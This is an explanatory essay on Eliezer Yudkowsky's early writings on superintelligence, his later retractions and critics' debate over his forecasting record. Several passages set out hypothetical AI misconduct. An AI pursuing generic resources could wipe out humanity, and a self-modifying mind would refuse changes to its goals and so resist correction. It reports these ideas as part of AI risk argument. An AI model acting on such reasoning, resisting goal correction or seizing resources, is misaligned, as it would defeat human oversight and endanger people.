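In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), Yudkowsky traced his early confidence to his childhood. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, Jerry Pournelle's answer to predictions that the Earth was running out of resources. Yudkowsky came to see history as a long fight between the scientists who raised living standards and the people who tried to stop them. His confidence first weakened in 1997 or 1998, when other enthusiasts claimed that it would be easy to defend against nanotechnology, for instance with diamond walls. He replied that diamond doesn't stop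 a nuclear weapon, and during the argument he realized that intelligent life on Earth might not survive. He still planned to build AI as fast as possible, but now he wanted to finish it before anyone developed nanotechnology.

He remembered believing until then that only individual lives were at stake. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he likewise wrote that his early attitudes assumed superintelligence came "without a hint of danger". The old messages don't quite support this. In 1996 he was already writing about people being ground up for atoms, and in 1999 he told Bostrom that a failure in changing an AI's goals could mean "unbounded catastrophe". He saw at least some of the danger and had an argument for going ahead anyway.

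He remembered the argument itself better. The version in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* matches the steps he sent Bostrom, and the 1996 message contains the comparison he remembered making between the origin of morality and the origin of existence. The fault he stressed was that he had looked for any flaw in other people's positions but demanded much less of his own. Because he thought he had proved that meaninglessness could be ignored, he never felt he had to define "meaning" rigorously.

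He came to want a standard that left less room for choosing a side. *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008), the last post in the series, opens with a puzzle about a mathematician who has two children. If someone asks her whether at least one is a boy and she says yes, the chance that both are boys is 1/3. If she volunteers that at least one is a boy, that chance depends on how likely she was to say so with one child of each sex. If she would have mentioned the boy half the time in that case, the chance that both are boys is 1/2.

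### A backup morality

Yudkowsky's change of mind began in 2000, according to his essay *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), when he wondered whether some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life was meaningless. He could answer that in a meaningless world it wouldn't be particularly right to respect that preference. But people who held it would have a motive to oppose his project and support one that did respect it. He had thought his argument left nobody with a justified reason to fight over the Singularity, and these people would have one. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would presumably rather not die.

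Yudkowsky considered this a minor flaw and set out to fix it with a fallback morality. For the first time, he had to think about how to write morality into a program, instead of leaving the AI to discover it.

A message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians on 14 September 2000 supports this account. He wrote that, unlike two years earlier, he now believed programmers could give an AI default goals in case life had no meaning. His own goals had changed in the same way, and now covered both the case where morality is objective and the case where it is subjective. He said he needed to write a web page about Friendly AI. He was still very confident, saying that if he had to write a complete set of instructions for a superintelligence "RIGHT NOW", he could do it with some "dangerous shortcuts".

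The web page grew into *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which reflected only a partial change of mind. It separates the question of whether a new mind will benefit the world from the question of how to create one, and describes a design meant to make the mind benevolent. In 1998 he had expected the AI's intelligence to take care of both. But according to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he still saw Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the "unlikely event" that life was meaningless. Having a backup let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, without having to stop and rethink everything. He still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had the money.

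In the same post he recalled giving up on an open-source project around this time. Safety may have had little to do with that, because in his September 2000 note on the *Plan* he had attributed the change mainly to needing fewer resources. In January 2002, Yudkowsky was still sending a newcomer to his questions and answers on the meaning of life, though he called them "a bit obsolete" in light of *Creating Friendly AI*.

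### Optimization processes

In 2002 Yudkowsky was comparing natural selection and human intelligence as two opposite ways of producing a design. He recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he then invented a third for a science-fiction story. It was a physical effect, without thoughts or wishes, that made a certain outcome happen and therefore also brought about whatever had to come before it. Like the other two, it narrowed the future to a small range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

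An AI of this kind needs a model that predicts the results of its possible actions, and a utility function that ranks those results. The two are separate. A chess program, for example, looks ahead and scores the positions it might reach. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will use the same skill to lose, and making it look further ahead doesn't change the scoring. Yudkowsky had thought of intelligence as wisdom, so it seemed natural to him that a wiser mind would choose better goals. When he came to think of it as a mechanism, he saw that it would steer toward whatever its utility function ranked highest, good or bad.

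He then looked back at what the interim goal system would have done. Since the AI didn't know what G was, the obvious things to pursue were those that help with almost any goal, such as energy and computers. He concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and filled the universe with generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use", in preparation for a goal it never found.

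In the comments, a reader called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process of this kind, including his own. Yudkowsky agreed that humans don't maximise expected utility. This is a fair limit on the concept, but the old argument still fails, because the possibility of even one superintelligence with a worthless goal refutes it.

Yudkowsky dated the full realisation to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that he had never really believed that "Nature was allowed to kill me" even when he had good reasons for taking a risk. He refused to say that he had almost destroyed the world, because he thought the claim would flatter him. He also refused to excuse himself for having no code ready to run, since he had fully intended to write it. He decided to stop, and to say that he didn't yet know how to build an AI safely.

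A commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* remembered most of this happening about a year earlier, and recalled "intense relief" when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. Both accounts may be right, since Yudkowsky no longer relied on interim goals alone by 2001, and became convinced in 2002 that they would have been fatal. His admission doesn't depend on his memory in 2008, because he had already called himself mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences) in the 2004 message.

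Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, criticized Yudkowsky's new policy in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected this approach to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so someone less careful would probably build one first. Another commenter replied that there was no point in building it sooner without knowing that the outcome would be good.

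## What did he withdraw, and what do critics and defenders make of it?

Yudkowsky declared his early writings out of date several times, with different wording and cut-off dates. Most of these notices are less specific than people who cite them tend to assume.

### The notices

The earliest disavowal is Yudkowsky's September 2000 note on *The Plan to Singularity*, in which he withdrew much of his strategy but not his aim. The text below the note still included his promise, "I intend to spend my life making it real." His doubts about the moral argument began around the same time, but he didn't mention them in the note.

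He later put a much broader notice on his homepage. Tiiba, a commenter on LessWrong, quoted an early version in which Yudkowsky called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete". He told readers to assume that anything from 2001 or earlier was by a different person who happened to have the same name, and described 2002 to 2003 as "an iffy call". By June 2022 he had shortened the notice, removing the remark about 2002 to 2003. He still attributed writing from 2001 or earlier to a different person, and had added "I do not share his opinions".

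On the site's Singularity page, Yudkowsky put the cut-off at 2002 instead, calling everything up to then "completely obsolete". An entry further down mentions a book that is "now supposed to come out in late 2006", so he probably wrote at least that part in 2005 or 2006. The page also uses the name MIRI, which dates from 2013, so he edited it later.

The extra year matters for *Singularity Fun Theory*, dated 25 January 2002, in which Yudkowsky asked whether people who lived for a million years would run out of things to enjoy. He thought they wouldn't if they stayed emotionally involved in problems that were always new. He added that if morality turned out to be objective, fun would probably have little to do with the real problem and the paper would be irrelevant. So he still took objective morality seriously in 2002, which is a reason to prefer the later cut-off. The essay's own notice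 is more helpful than either general one because it names the series of posts that replaced the essay.

The compiler of a list of his publications for LessWrong went further, writing that, to their knowledge, everything he had written on AI before 2006 was obsolete because the field moves so quickly. This was the compiler's judgement rather than Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky did three different things: he updated a plan, disowned a body of work and refuted an argument. The table lists the writings affected.

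| Writing | "2001 or earlier" | "2002 or earlier" | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Staring into the Singularity* (1996) | Disowned | Obsolete | In 2008 he refuted the belief that superintelligences would be ethical |
| *Algernon's Law* (1996) | Disowned | Obsolete | None in the notices |
| *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998) | Disowned | Obsolete | In 2008 he refuted the interim goal system |
| *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) | Disowned | Obsolete | A seed AI might take fewer resources |
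| *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) | Not covered | Obsolete | He had written a replacement |
| *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) | Not covered | Obsolete | No longer useful for building AI |

The general notices give no reasons for withdrawing individual documents, so a reader of *Algernon's Law* can't tell whether Yudkowsky came to think the law was false, thought the surgery was a bad idea, or just didn't want to be judged by an essay he wrote at seventeen.

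Tiiba asked which ideas Yudkowsky had given up and what had replaced them. Another reader answered with the moral argument, and illustrated its failure with two superintelligences that are identical except that a gnome at the start of one's decision procedure changes every "maximize value" to "minimize value". The two are equally intelligent but do opposite things. This answer summarises the refutation well but leaves out the designs, the bottlenecks and the dates. Yudkowsky was using the term "Friendly AI" by September 2000, about two years before the date he gives for fully realising his mistake, so the reader was wrong to think he coined it when he saw this flaw.

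### What he kept

Yudkowsky says on his homepage that he doesn't share his younger self's opinions, but on the same page he explains I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and says this is the kind of AI he works on. The intelligence explosion was the main idea of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, so he can't have meant the disavowal literally.

He also kept some of the argument about faster researchers for a while. In about 2004 he attended a talk by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected Moore's Law to continue on the same track for decades after computers matched the human brain. Yudkowsky asked whether AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people would speed up Moore's Law. Kurzweil replied that their faster research was what would keep it on track. *Staring into the Singularity* had opened with the same question, and Yudkowsky had given up that essay's moral argument at least a year before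 the talk. On the Singularity page, however, he wrote that the kind of Singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's Law.

Yudkowsky still thought it mattered enormously what a self-improving mind would do with its own goals, but he had reversed his answer. In the 1990s he expected a mind to lose its arbitrary goals as it redesigned itself. The Singularity page has an argument for the opposite, about a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, and he knows the pill would make him kill them, so he refuses it. In the same way, a mind that can predict the effects of changing its goals will judge the change by its current goals and usually reject it. If so, the goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself could decide the future, and nobody can count on that mind to correct bad goals.

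Yudkowsky offered this only as a rough argument about minds that can modify themselves precisely. A mind that changes itself clumsily might lose its goals by accident, but there would still be no reason to expect it to end up with good ones, as his old plan required.

He stood by part of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a book chapter due out in 2006. According to LessWrong's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, it divides general intelligence into five levels of organisation, with code at the bottom. Yudkowsky no longer thought the theory useful for building an AI from scratch, but considered it "a decent hypothesis" about how human intelligence evolved. The chapter is from 2002, and he defended part of it on the same page where he called everything from that year completely obsolete.

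### Garfinkel's case

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has made the most detailed argument that the early forecasts still count against Yudkowsky. Garfinkel (2022) wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* shortly after Yudkowsky had written that humanity was almost certain to die and could at best "die with dignity". He argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He thought Yudkowsky had a mixed record and tended to hold dramatic views with too much confidence.

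Two of his examples are from the period Yudkowsky disowned. One is the belief that nanotechnology would arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010", and by default lead to human extinction. The other is the Singularity Institute's 2001 forecast that its AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

The nanotechnology example is stronger evidence of overconfidence than the AI forecast. Yudkowsky wrote of the "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" and organised his plans around the danger. The AI forecast was wrong, because 2020 passed without such an AI, but it was more careful than Garfinkel's quotation suggests. A commenter on Garfinkel's post supplied the next sentence, which describes the dates as "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. Garfinkel could have given more weight to the institute's programming language, Flare. According to its documentation,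 Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could, but the institute cancelled it two years later. Garfinkel wasn't sure, though, that Yudkowsky had written that text himself.

Garfinkel labelled his examples "cherry-picked" from the start, and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He later explained that he had meant to argue that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career, and had taken the first examples that came to mind. When he realised he couldn't show that they were representative, he dropped the claim but kept the examples. He also conceded that he had done little to defend his conclusion about deference.

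Garfinkel didn't count Yudkowsky's other predictions, which limits what the list can establish. Five bad predictions out of six would be a terrible record, but five out of fifty might be a very good one. Garfinkel still believed that the record suggested a substantial bias.

### A teenager's essays?

One commenter compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's old high-school essays. He said that at that age he had believed, among other things, that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. He also said he could find worse opinions for every leader of the effective altruism movement, and thought Yudkowsky was an easy target only because Yudkowsky had been honest enough to write his opinions down.

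Garfinkel had already mentioned Yudkowsky's age in the post. Garfinkel replied that twenty isn't all that young, that Yudkowsky had thought about the subject a great deal, and that the old belief closely resembled the current one, since both held that a new technology was about to kill everyone. In his reflections, Garfinkel added that school essays don't usually lead someone to found an organisation and spend years on the problem.

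Yudkowsky's age at the time caused some confusion, because another commenter thought the nanotechnology passage dated from 1996. But it mentions an experimental result from 1999, so he was still revising it at nineteen or twenty. Garfinkel has the stronger argument in this exchange. A belief that someone builds a career on is better evidence of their judgement than one they picked up at school, although judgement can improve a lot in twenty years.

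Garfinkel's main example from Yudkowsky's later work is a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined a small team finding some deep insights, building an AI in a basement, and starting an intelligence explosion with little computing power. Hanson put more weight on computing power and on what he called content, roughly what an AI knows. Garfinkel thought AI had since developed more as Hanson expected, though Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand that now looks like a dead end. The commenter who defended Yudkowsky's youth also defended Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast and still expected sudden progress.

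Hanson was closer to right about the need for computing power. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had already expected original design to matter more than hardware, although he wanted to spread the work among many volunteers and companies instead of leaving it to one small team. He therefore still held at least one of his early mistaken views after every cut-off date in his notices.

### Did he correct himself?

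Defenders also pointed out that Yudkowsky had repeatedly and publicly disowned the old work. Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky had disowned it for other reasons. In the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky explains why he took so long to worry about an AI's goals, but says much less about why his dates were wrong or why he had been so sure about nanotechnology. Another commenter added that disavowing a prediction doesn't remove it from anyone's record. That is true, but what Yudkowsky learned still matters, because someone who has understood a mistake is less likely to repeat it.

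The best evidence on this is a dialogue he published in December 2021, six months before Garfinkel's post. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked forecasts that work out how much computing power the brain uses and then look up when computers will have as much. He argued that the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available, which can be put on a graph
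- how much people know about building minds, which is much harder to measure
- how much computing power an AI needs at each level of that knowledge, about which almost nothing is known

Knowing the first doesn't help without knowing the other two. Yudkowsky made this mistake in his own 1996 forecast, and in the dialogue he admits that the trick "also didn't work when a certain teenager tried it".

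Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, had read a draft and thought Yudkowsky should acknowledge his own early forecasts. Yudkowsky agreed somewhat reluctantly, because he disliked people who get something wrong and then argue that nobody else could do better. He quoted his 1999 prediction that a seed AI would take off in 2020 and that a nanotechnological war would come before 2015. He then had an imaginary critic conclude that the young Yudkowsky must have a deep character defect. He replied that almost nobody put probability distributions on forecasts in 1999. He also thought that being "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed" had helped him, whereas a more dignified forecaster would have given a range too wide to be proved wrong.

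Garfinkel was therefore too harsh, at least about AI dates, when he said Yudkowsky had never seemed to take his early misses into account. In the same dialogue, Yudkowsky also admitted that in his debate with Hanson he had underestimated how well AI systems would scale and generalise without special work for each field. He mentions the nanotechnology war he wrongly predicted but doesn't explain why he had expected it, and Garfinkel said he had found no account of what Yudkowsky learned from that error. The excuse about 1999 is also weak. A commenter pointed out that Hanson, whom Yudkowsky knew from the Extropians list, had written about betting on scientific questions as early as 1990. Yudkowsky had himself been giving percentages for his views on superintelligent morality.

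### Do pioneers deserve more trust?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong lesson. He wrote that most people with a cleaner record had never made a big claim, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He would correct for the overconfidence but still give great weight to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views, because the community had moved toward them over the previous decade.

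Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities are different skills. Someone may adopt an idea early because they have better foresight, or because they are willing to believe it before there is enough evidence. By then, he thought, most people in the debate already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying was closer to 5% or 99%.

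Ngo thought few decisions depended on such numbers. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, disagreed, using spending on preventing deadly pandemics as an example. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, that work can save humanity in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it can do so in half of all cases, which makes it 5,000 times as valuable. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was about 95%, which would still make the work a tenth as valuable as it would be at 50%. Ngo answered that people should weigh whole worldviews against each other instead of taking single numbers from one of them. This may well be the better way to use a pioneer's ideas, but someone dividing a budget between pandemics and AI still has to decide how much weight to give each worldview.

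### After the 2025 book

The early work came up again when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* cited the failed forecast of "2008 or 2010" against the book, but omitted the range up to 2020 and the warning that the forecast was a guess.

The forecast also has limited bearing on the book's central claim, which is conditional. As DT Next quotes it, everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". A wrong date from 2001 is a reason to distrust Yudkowsky on when such a machine will arrive, and perhaps to distrust his confidence in general, but it doesn't show what the machine would do. Early dates are also less unusual now, as most current estimates for human-level AI run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.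 *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews an influential forecast that Yudkowsky had attacked in his 2021 dialogue, and finds its central date in the 2050s no longer plausible. But the article also finds that the forecast was right about the importance of scale, and that its assumptions mostly held up better than its challengers'.

In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile review in the *New Statesman*, Watkins (2025) divides Yudkowsky's career into three stages. At first he was ecstatic about superhuman intelligence, then he thought it might be dangerous but could be given human values, and now he denies that it ever could be. This outline is fair but oversimplifies the first and last stages. By 1998 Yudkowsky had already accepted that superintelligences might take people apart for their atoms, and the sentence from the book covers only current techniques. Watkins also has him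 starting LessWrong before he wrote *Coding a Transhuman AI*, but LessWrong came about a decade later.

Watkins argues more broadly that Yudkowsky was never really writing about AI, and that all his work comes from a fear of death. The early messages don't fit this well, since in 1998 Yudkowsky was willing to die if the Singularity required it. He later refused to accept such a bargain, which was one of the main changes in his thinking.

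Some readers still value the essays he disowned. In July 2023 the programmer and entrepreneur George Hotz included Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity* in a list of five links that had shaped how he thinks.
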